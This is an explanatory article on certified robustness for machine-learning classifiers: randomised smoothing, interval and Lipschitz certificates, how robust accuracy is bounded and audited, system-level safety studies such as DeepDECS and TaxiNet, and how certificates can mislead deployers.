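# The societal impact of certified robustness and defence research for machine learning

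## What do certificates and defences against adversarial attack provide?

Defence research aims to make machine learning models hard to fool. Within it, researchers in certified robustness try to prove that a model's answer stays the same when somebody alters the input within stated limits. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might label an email as spam or legitimate mail, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes work from 2004 on fooling simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that mislead neural networks, and the field grew quickly after that.

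### Adversarial examples, threat models and distances

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a different answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but Google's image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

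Such a small change can matter because a network adds up many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them. Suppose one unit takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the unfavourable direction then moves the sum by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,528, the sum moves by more than 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

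Whether a model counts as robust depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can change, see and query. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send inputs and read the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Defence papers often assume a white-box attacker, because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one. The threat model also sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input.

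A budget is measured as a distance, and two distances are in common use. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the input, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but none of them by much. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it out. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

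The two scales are easy to confuse. A common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by that amount produces an ℓ2 distance of about 12 (0.031 times the square root of 150,528). Most of the ℓ2 certificates below cover distances between 0.5 and 3. Neither scale suits text well, because words are discrete and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

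### Empirical defences and their record

An empirical defence has survived known attacks but has no proof of robustness. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training, label them correctly and train the model on them as well. Mathematically, they look for the model weights that minimise the loss (the penalty for wrong answers) under the worst perturbation within the budget. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still got wrong was 81.4%.

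Nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so training uses the worst one that a particular attack finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of robust network design, points out that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and that developers can only measure the resulting robustness against known attacks.

Other empirical defences have done much worse. Many attacks search for an adversarial example by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. A defence can block that search by making the gradient useless, but the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on this effect. The paper's attacks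 defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's paper had chosen.

Their paper explained how to avoid the mistake, but later researchers kept making it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences. This time the defences' creators had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, but had not tuned them well enough. No single strategy broke all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

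The pattern has a structural cause, since an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. It is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and it depends on which attacks were known at the time. Adversarial training has held up best. A version that Athalye and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, kept 47% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. That is much better than the defences that fell to zero, but the model was still wrong more than half the time under attack. According to a summary in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also scales poorly with model size and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

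### What a certificate states

A certificate replaces the record of survived attacks with a proof, or with a statement that holds with a stated high probability, that the model's answer is constant within a given distance of an input. That distance is the certified radius. The property behind it is local robustness. A model F is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

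A valid certificate holds against every method of finding an adversarial example inside the radius, including methods that nobody has invented yet, because the definition does not depend on the attack. It also does not require the model's answer to be correct, so a wrong answer can be certified. A certified defence is a way of training or running a model so that its answers can come with such certificates.

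A certifier is the program that checks the condition. In the terms set out by Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a certifier is sound if it issues a certificate only where the model is locally robust. It is also complete if every refusal comes with an adversarial example inside the radius. An incomplete certifier may refuse because its method was too coarse to finish the proof, so its refusal does not show whether there is an adversarial example nearby.

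Complete certifiers are preferable, but they take too much computation to use on large networks. Complete certification of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. In 2019, exact methods could handle networks of up to around 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). *SoK* (2020), a systematic survey of the field, found that complete methods, and the tightest of the deterministic incomplete ones, could only handle models of the size used for CIFAR-10. Work on larger models has therefore gone into incomplete certifiers, and the three main families differ in what they give up to get a proof.

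### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies an answer by classifying many noisy copies of an input and calculating the distance from that input within which the majority answer must stay the same. Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

1. The developer picks a noise level σ and trains an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, on images with random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of that strength.
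2. For a new input, the program makes a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the paper's experiments), classifies each one and takes the most frequent class, A, as its guess.
3. It then makes a much larger batch, 100,000 copies, and counts how often A comes up.
4. From the count it computes pA, a cautious lower bound on the probability of A under the noise. The procedure allows a chance of at most 0.1% that the bound is too high. The upper bound on any other class, pB, is 1 − pA.
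5. If pA is above one half, the program returns A with a certified radius. If not, it abstains, which means that it refuses to answer.

The radius, measured in ℓ2 distance, is

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel by about 163 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each, and the smoothed classifier would still return A. A more decisive vote gives a larger radius, which rises to about 1.16 when pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01.

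The vote at one point limits how much the vote at a nearby point can differ. The noisy copies of the original and of the altered input form two clouds that overlap heavily when the alteration is small next to σ, so the base classifier must behave similarly on both. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all classifiers that give A with probability pA around the original, the one that loses the most votes for A after a shift of length d splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That classifier still gives A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.64 gives Φ(1.28 − 1.28), which is exactly one half, so any larger shift could change the majority. The bound is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the votes alone.

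The method is attractive because its theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. It works with a network of any size and design, provided the network can recognise images through heavy noise. Smoothing was the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The noise also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which was 67%, 57% and 44% for the classifiers behind those three figures.

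The other drawback is computation time. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images, and it needed 10,000 copies to reduce abstentions to 1%. An attacker can also try to force an abstention by altering an input until the vote is nearly even. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the model, which the original theorem does not need.

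*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method, also objects that a certificate that holds only with high probability can be false, and that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out where security is critical. The objection about computing time seems stronger. In the favourable case where all noisy copies agree, the formula in Cohen and colleagues' paper implies that doubling the number of copies lowers the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million with no loss of radius. But it would also double a run of 110 seconds, which is harder to accept than a small chance of error.

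### Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with a range, from the value minus ε to the value plus ε, and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer, without sampling. Suppose a unit computes twice its first input minus its second, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1. The first input then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4, so the output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. If, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

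This gives a deterministic proof, with no chance of a false certificate, but the ranges tend to widen. Each layer treats its inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once, which is often impossible, and after many layers the ranges may be too wide to prove anything. Convex relaxation, a related technique, tracks sloped boundaries instead of plain ranges and usually gets tighter bounds, but takes more computation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper critical of how researchers present certificates, list the drawbacks: developers must train the network with an extra loss term that keeps the ranges narrow, the choice of network designs is limited, and time and memory become prohibitive for complex models or high-dimensional data. (They call these methods "exact", meaning free of sampling error, though the methods are incomplete in the sense used above.)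 These methods suit small networks with inputs of modest size, where the developer controls training from the start.

Lipschitz methods limit how sensitive the whole network can be to changes in its input. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves. Suppose each class score has this property and the highest score leads the next by a margin m. Per unit of distance, the highest score can fall by at most L and any other can rise by at most L, so the predicted class cannot change within a radius of m/(2L). A margin of 1 and a constant of 1 give a radius of 0.5. Because the network already produces these scores, certification takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

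A small L is hard to get. The simplest bound for a network multiplies the bounds of its layers, so ten layers that can each double a difference give a constant of 1,024 and a radius close to zero. Designers now build networks whose constant is 1 by construction. That restricts the architecture, and Cullen and colleagues report that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii. Lipschitz methods have been catching up. *LipNeXt* scales the approach to models with a billion parameters, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing together as the leading methods for ℓ2 perturbations. Lipschitz networks suit a developer who can design the model around the certificate and needs an immediate result for each input. Someone who has to certify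 a large existing classifier will usually need smoothing, and may have to retrain the classifier on noisy images or put a noise-removing model in front of it.

### Training, evaluation and inference

People use "certified defence" for activities at different points in a model's life, each with a different guarantee. Mangal and colleagues distinguish three such activities.

Developers can include the bounds in the training objective, so that the model learns weights that make proofs easy to find. This training does not by itself guarantee anything about the inputs the model later receives.

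Before deployment, a developer can run the certifier over a test set and report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier verifies at budget ε. This figure is an average for data like the test data, not a guarantee about the next input. Computing it can also be slow. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each, or about 15 hours on one processor. At that rate, the full validation set of 50,000 images would take about two months.

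At inference, when the model is in use, the certifier can check each input, and the system abstains whenever the check fails. This is the only stage at which a certificate applies to an answer that somebody is about to act on. The check adds computation to every query, and the deployer needs a plan for the abstentions, such as passing them to a human reviewer. A system that abstains on one input in eight, as smoothing did in its fast setting, sends that reviewer a lot of work.

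### Contested settings, dual use and the people affected

Certificates and defences matter most in contested settings, where a capable opponent has reason to make the model fail. Face recognition for benefit claims is one example. Vassilev and colleagues recount that ID.me, a company that checks identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In a later fraud case worth 2.5 million dollars, prosecutors said that the suspect had used wigs. The same source describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

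None of these tricks has to stay within a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bound, and wearing a wig exceeds such a bound. A certificate's guarantee is exact, but it covers only attacks within the threat model it assumes.

Knowledge about how models fail can also serve both protective and harmful ends. Athalye and colleagues released working code for their attacks so that other researchers could test defences properly, but anyone who wants to defeat one of those defences can run the same code. Defences can also serve either end, because they make a model harder for anyone to fool, whatever the model is used for.

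Four groups have a stake in certificates and defences, and their interests can differ widely, as the benefits check shows. Deployers, here the agencies, choose the model and the threat model, and they pay for fraud and computation. Users, such as a caseworker who acts on the result, need to know when to trust it. The people subject to the model, here the claimants, seldom choose it, but they bear the delay when it abstains and the loss when it is wrong. Attackers want the model to fail, in this case mostly for money. In other deployments, an attacker may be someone who has broken no law and wants to stop a face recognition system from tracking them.

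## What can practitioners learn about a model's limits?

A benefits agency choosing a face matcher wants to know how often the matcher would fail if fraudsters set out to fool it. The exact answer is given by the model's true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and for which no alteration within the budget ε would change the answer. Exact methods are too slow to compute it for a large network, but certificates and attacks can bound it. A certificate proves that an input has no adversarial example within the budget, so verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack produces such an example, so empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound.

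### Bounds from both sides

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best available attack changes its answer on 200 of those, and the certifier certifies 620 of the remaining 700. The model's true robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 62% and 70%.

The attack produced an adversarial example for each of the 200 images on which it succeeded, and the tester can look for what these images have in common, such as a class, a camera or poor lighting. The attack failed on another 80 images that the certifier could not certify. For each of these, either the certifier's bounds were too loose or the attack was too weak. Narrowing the bracket requires running a slower certifier or a stronger attack on those 80 images.

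A better attack next year might reduce the upper end from 70% to 65%, but no attack within the budget can push it below the lower end of 62%. The defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018 had much larger drops. The two figures bound the same quantity only if they are for the same model, distance and budget.

The width of the bracket depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Mangal and colleagues report that, on a small adversarially trained network, the best certifiers for finished models could need five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of cases. At that rate, a run over 1,000 images would take about three and a half days and leave at least 200 undecided. They conclude that certification is useful mainly when the developer builds it into training. An agency that buys a finished model from a vendor should expect a wide bracket.

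### From the test set to unseen inputs

The bracket so far describes 1,000 particular images. To extend it to images that the model has yet to receive, Mangal and colleagues point to standard statistical results such as Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. For n images and a permitted error probability δ, the margin is

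t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.043, a margin of about 4 percentage points. The tester can say with 95% confidence that true robust accuracy on unseen data lies between about 58% and 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The margin is 6 points for the 500 ImageNet images on which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported their smoothing results, and 14 points for a single class with 100 test images.

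The inequality assumes that the tester draws the images independently, from the same source as the inputs in deployment, and fixes the number in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners commonly assemble 10 to 50 test cases and choose each new case based on earlier results. Even 50 cases drawn at random would have a margin of 19 points. If the tester picks difficult cases instead, the inequality does not apply, because the cases are no longer a random sample of the inputs the model will receive.

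Zhou and colleagues use "robust" more broadly than certification researchers do, to mean that a system performs adequately on every sizeable group of inputs. They describe the same asymmetry, in that one weak group disproves robustness but passing a targeted test does not establish it. They address this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the target is 90% accuracy, and an auditor with a stake of 1 bets that accuracy on some group of inputs is only 70%. The auditor picks a group and draws a case from it at random. A failure multiplies the stake by 3 (0.3 divided by 0.1), and a success multiplies it by 0.78 (0.7 divided by 0.9). If every group meets the target, the stake cannot grow on average, however the auditor chooses the groups, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Three failures in a row would bring it to 27, which is enough to conclude that the model has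 a weak group.

In experiments, some audits needed as few as 20 observations to conclude that a model performs poorly on some group. Concluding that no such group exists is much harder, because it requires showing that the auditor's search would eventually find one if it existed. A certificate covers small changes to a given input without such a search.

### Accuracy under any attacker within the budget

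Deployers need correct answers, but a certificate only covers whether an answer stays constant. In October 2023, Mangal and colleagues connected certificates to accuracy by proving that if an attacker moves each input by at most ε, by any method, the model's accuracy on the altered inputs is at least as high as its verified robust accuracy on the unaltered ones.

If an input has a certificate at budget ε, the model's answer is guaranteed to stay the same when an attacker moves the input by no more than ε. An answer that was correct before the attack is therefore still correct, provided that the true label also stays the same. Under that condition, the model's accuracy under attack is at least as high as its verified robust accuracy, which counts only the inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. It may be higher, because the model may also get some of the other inputs right.

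The theorem assumes that the true label is constant within ε of each natural input, and that natural inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart. If two inputs of different classes were closer, an attacker could move both to the midpoint, where any single answer would be wrong for one of them. If ε is 0.5, every photograph of a cat must be at least 1.0 away from every photograph of a dog. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which standard image datasets met this condition. The assumption is less safe for a task such as grading disease severity from scans, where two patients on either side of a threshold may have nearly identical images, and a classifier that gives both the same grade is wrong about one of them.

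The same assumption bears on whether certification must reduce accuracy. Researchers have often held that a model must lose accuracy to become robust, and one well-known mathematical argument for this uses classes that overlap. Mangal and colleagues object that overlapping classes contain points with no single right answer, so nobody should expect robustness there. When the classes are 2ε apart, a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust exists. Klas Leino, one of the paper's co-authors, showed in 2023 that for some such classifier, a simple Lipschitz check also finds the exact radius at every point.

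An ideal classifier can exist without anyone knowing how to train it. Leino's result also implies that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would. Practitioners today do lose accuracy, as the smoothing figures for ImageNet show, but the loss seems to come from current methods and is shrinking. Mangal and colleagues report that the best verified robust accuracy of deterministic methods on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 rose by more than half within a few years. Their comparison covered only small perturbations, up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, which is enough to change one pixel by 36 brightness levels.

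### What a deployer can do with an abstention

The theorem above is about averages. Mangal and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for a system that checks every input in use and abstains when the check fails. If the system answers, its answer is the one the unaltered input would have received. This holds because the certificate covers everything within ε of the input that arrived, including the original if somebody altered it by at most ε. The deployer therefore does not need to know whether anybody tampered with the input.

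To continue the invented example, suppose the certifier also certifies 30 of the 100 images the model gets wrong. The system then answers 650 images and abstains on 350. Of its answers, 620 are right, or 95%, compared with 90% for the model alone. If the deployer passes the 350 abstentions to a person, that person finds 280 cases where the model was right and 70 where it was wrong. Catching one error therefore takes five reviews on average, which a clinic might accept but the operator of a spam filter would not.

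The check compares much more favourably under attack. Without it, the attack in the example raises the number of wrong answers from 100 to 300. With it, an attacker who stays within the budget cannot produce a wrong answer on any of the 900 images that the model classifies correctly. The attacker can still force abstentions, so the deployer trades wrong answers for delay. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who waits and for how long. Instead of referring the image to a person, a deployer could also ask for a second photograph or have a vehicle slow down.

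### Sensible features and scale

Mangal and colleagues also make a case for robustness that has less to do with attackers. They argue that a model must be robust to be conceptually sound, meaning that it relies on features people would accept as reasons for its answer. They imagine a model that labels a photograph of a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, and tennis balls often appeared with dogs in the training data. An adversarial perturbation exposes the same fault more clearly. It is designed to mean nothing to a person, so if it changes the answer, the model must depend on something in the input that no person would accept as a reason.

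This is convincing, but a model that relies on unsound features can still pass a robustness check. The tennis-ball model could keep its answer under every small perturbation, because a small perturbation does not remove a tennis ball. Its certificates would be valid even though it relied on the ball. A practitioner can therefore treat a failed robustness check as a sign of unsound features, but has to look for large unsound features in other ways, such as testing the model on cats with tennis balls. Mangal and colleagues argue for the connection between robustness and sound features but do not measure it.

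Certifiers can handle some natural variations, however. A rotated photograph is usually far from the original in ℓ2 distance, but a rotation has only one parameter, its angle. Mangal and colleagues describe work that bounds this angle rather than the change in pixels. A practitioner whose cameras may be tilted could use such a bound directly.

Mangal and colleagues give two reasons why larger models and more data do not supply robustness by themselves. First, adversarial examples lie away from the natural inputs that a training set samples, so a bigger sample of natural inputs need not cover them. Second, the largest classifiers and generative models of 2023 still had adversarial examples, especially when developers had relied on standard training. The second reason is based on particular models and does not measure how robustness changes as models grow, so scale may still help a little.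 Several studies they cite found that robust models need more capacity than ordinary ones, which suggests that size is useful to a developer who is already training for robustness.

### Does robustness make a whole system safer?

Classifiers usually work inside larger systems, and a deployer wants to know whether the whole system is safe. Mangal and colleagues claim that a more robust classifier can help, citing two studies of autonomous systems. Ravi Mangal and Corina Păsăreanu co-wrote both studies and the paper that makes the claim, so the studies are not independent support.

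*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a three-stage method for designing the controller, the software that decides what a system does next.

1. The engineer runs the network and one or more checks on a representative test set, and counts how often the network is right when each check passes and when it fails.
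2. A program puts these rates into a probabilistic model of the system.
3. A search finds the controller settings that meet the safety requirements in that model and give the best trade-offs between competing aims.

During operation, the controller receives the network's answer and the result of each check, and can act more cautiously after a failed one. Calinescu and colleagues tried two checks. The confidence check passes if the calibrated network gives its preferred class a probability of at least 0.8. The robustness check passes if a Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same for all inputs within an ℓ2 distance of 0.05.

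Mangal and colleagues tested the method on two simulated applications. In one, a robot moves between waypoints while a network predicts whether it will collide with another moving object, and the controller decides whether to wait. The robot had to finish its journey as quickly as possible, with at least a 90% chance of finishing without a collision. In the other, a network classifies a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using data such as eye movements and heart rate from a driving-simulator study. The controller chooses alerts that keep both risk and nuisance low over a 45-minute trip. Neither network takes camera images as input, although they present the study as evidence about vision.

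The checks separated reliable answers from unreliable ones. In the robot application, the confidence check passed 28,843 of 49,000 test cases. When the robot's path was clear, the network correctly classified it as clear in 95% of the cases that passed and 50% of those that failed. In the driver application, the robustness check alone passed slightly under half of the test cases.

Better information led to better controllers. A preprint of the same work, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), scores each set of controllers by its average distance from the trade-offs that perfect perception would allow, so lower scores are better. The preprint required only a 75% chance of a collision-free journey. The two columns use different scales.

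| Checks available to the controller | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence only | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness only | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The robustness check alone removed about a third of the shortfall for the robot and about three quarters for the driver alerts, which supports the claim that robustness can improve a whole system. But the confidence check, which proves nothing, did about as well in the first application and better in the second. It is also far cheaper. In the journal version it took 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while running both checks in the driver application took 110 milliseconds. (Even the longer time is acceptable there, since the relevant United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.)

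DeepDECS uses the certificate as a statistical indicator. The certificate proves that an answer is constant, and the controller relies on the observation that constant answers were more often correct in the test set. Calinescu and colleagues point out that the method would work even with a check that was reliably wrong, just as people can decide when to take an umbrella using a forecast that always predicts the opposite of what happens. The guarantees no longer hold if conditions drift away from those in the test set, for example when snow covers a landscape that the network learned in summer.

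Neither simulation included an attacker, and a certificate's main advantage over a confidence score should appear when there is one. Attackers can make a network give wrong answers with high confidence. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was just above the threshold used here, though its confidence scores were not calibrated in the same way. A system-level study that included an attacker would test Mangal and colleagues' claim better than the two they cite.

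### An aircraft on a taxiway

The other study concerns TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller steers accordingly, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, or would turn more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

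A direct proof about the camera, the network and the weather together would be intractable, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced all three with a table of error rates. They sorted TaxiNet's estimates into a few categories and measured the error rates on 11,108 images. The table is useful even before any safety calculation. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the correct category 96% of the time when the aircraft was pointing left of the centreline, but only 52% of the time when it was pointing right. The researchers suggest that the camera's position may be the cause, and that developers could respond by training on more images taken when the aircraft is pointing right.

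They then added a guard that checks each image using rules extracted from the network's internal activations. The rules predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. They did not use a robustness certificate because TaxiNet outputs continuous numbers instead of classes, its internal functions did not suit the available tools, and the researchers had no access to its training data. These obstacles are probably common for anyone who has to assess a network that another company built.

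Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard. Accuracy on heading was 70% over all images and 76% on those that passed, which implies about 42% on those that failed. Accuracy on position rose less, from 62% to 66%. In the probabilistic model, the guarded aircraft was less likely to leave the taxiway or to turn too far, and the probability of an emergency stop was very small. That last probability looks too low, because the model gives each new image the same 82% chance of passing, whether or not the previous one passed. If low sun or a dirty lens caused the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too.

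The study supports a link between accuracy and safety, and shows that checking individual inputs can improve both. It does not test whether robustness would do the same. A certificate covers the worst case, so it might fit better into the kind of analysis in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which starts by assuming that TaxiNet's estimates could be wrong in any way.

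Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that the mix of images would stay the same over time, and later work shows how much this assumption matters. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, and analyses safety separately for each scenario. An average can hide such a difference. If a network were right 90% of the time by day and 50% at night, a test set split evenly between the two would give an accuracy of 70%, which is wrong for both. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes another response, which is to recompute a DeepDECS controller while the system is running, using fresh estimates of the network's errors.

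In simulations for *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a network guiding a taxiing aircraft mistook a runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The failure had nothing to do with lighting or noise. The researchers found it by working out which starting positions led to failure and then examining the images from those positions. A certificate for such an image could still be valid, because the network might make the same mistake after any small change to the pixels.

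## When does a certificate mislead the people who rely on it?

A certificate gives a distance from an input within which the model's answer stays the same. Cullen and colleagues argue that people are likely to think it also means that the answer is right and that nobody has tampered with the input. Neither follows from the proof, so they hold that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

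### The distance to a different answer

Research papers often describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That is accurate enough in an experiment, where the researcher knows that the test image is unaltered and what its correct label is. When a model is deployed, nobody knows the correct labels of its inputs or whether they have been altered. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe the radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. That nearest input may be an adversarial example if the original is unaltered and correctly classified. If an attacker has already altered the original, the model may give the nearest input another wrong label or the right one, and the certificate does not distinguish between these cases.

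One example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34, even pure static. On a benchmark with ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time. All its certificates are still valid, because changing the image cannot change its prediction.

A developer with labelled test data would notice the problem at once, because verified robust accuracy counts only correct answers and would be 10% or less. The example matters more for somebody like the caseworker in a benefits office, who sees one answer with one certificate and has no label to check the answer against.

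Cullen and colleagues conclude, correctly as a matter of logic, that a certificate does not by itself indicate whether somebody attacked the input. A certificate can still correlate with a correct answer, as it did in the DeepDECS simulations, but that correlation depends on the test data, and an attacker has good reason to produce inputs for which it fails.

The further suggestion that only the absence of a certificate is reliable and actionable information is harder to accept, because incomplete certifiers also refuse to certify good inputs, and attackers can force refusals.

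### What the inference-time guarantee assumes

Mangal and colleagues' guarantee for a system that checks every input in use holds only if the attacker stayed within ε. Their formal statement omits this limit, which appears in the proof and the surrounding discussion, and concludes that whenever the system answers, the input "is not an adversarial example". Anyone who read the theorem on its own would come away with the assurance that Cullen and colleagues deny.

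The two claims are compatible once the condition is restored. If ε is 0.5 and an attacker moves a photograph by 4, the altered photograph can still have a valid certificate, but the original lies far outside the certified region around the altered one and may have had a different answer. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within ε and add only that the unchanged answer may have been wrong to begin with.

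A certifier can measure the region around the input it receives, but not how far an attacker moved that input, because the system never receives the original input. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to make an assumption about that distance.

Suppose the original input has a certificate of radius r for one class, and the attacker's altered input has a certificate of radius R for another. The two certified regions cannot overlap, because an input in both would need two different answers. The attacker must therefore have moved the input by at least r + R. This improves security by ruling out all smaller attacks, but how much it helps depends on whether larger attacks are difficult or conspicuous.

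Many attacks that fall outside the certified radius are neither difficult to carry out nor suspicious in context. Mangal and colleagues themselves list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition systems, and patches that make a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Suppose a pair of patterned glasses covers 5% of a 224 by 224 colour image and changes each value there by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered image is then at an ℓ2 distance of about 26 from the original, while the ImageNet certificates described earlier covered distances only up to 3.

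Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called the usual threat model both too weak, because real attackers need not respect it, and too strong, because it lets the attacker adjust every pixel. They defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that a proof needs a formal definition of when two images look alike to a person, and nobody can write one down. Using a second neural network to judge similarity would not help, since an attacker could fool both networks at once. This is a good reason to study small perturbations, but it is not a reason for a deployer to expect fraudsters to use only those.

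### Converting one distance into another

An attacker can also exceed the budget with very small changes, if the certificate measures size in one distance and the attacker works in another. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of t can reach an ℓ2 distance of t√d by changing all of an image's d values. The ℓ∞ radius that an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees is therefore

t = r / √d.

A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so its dimension d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. Covering the common ℓ∞ budget of about 8 levels would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74.

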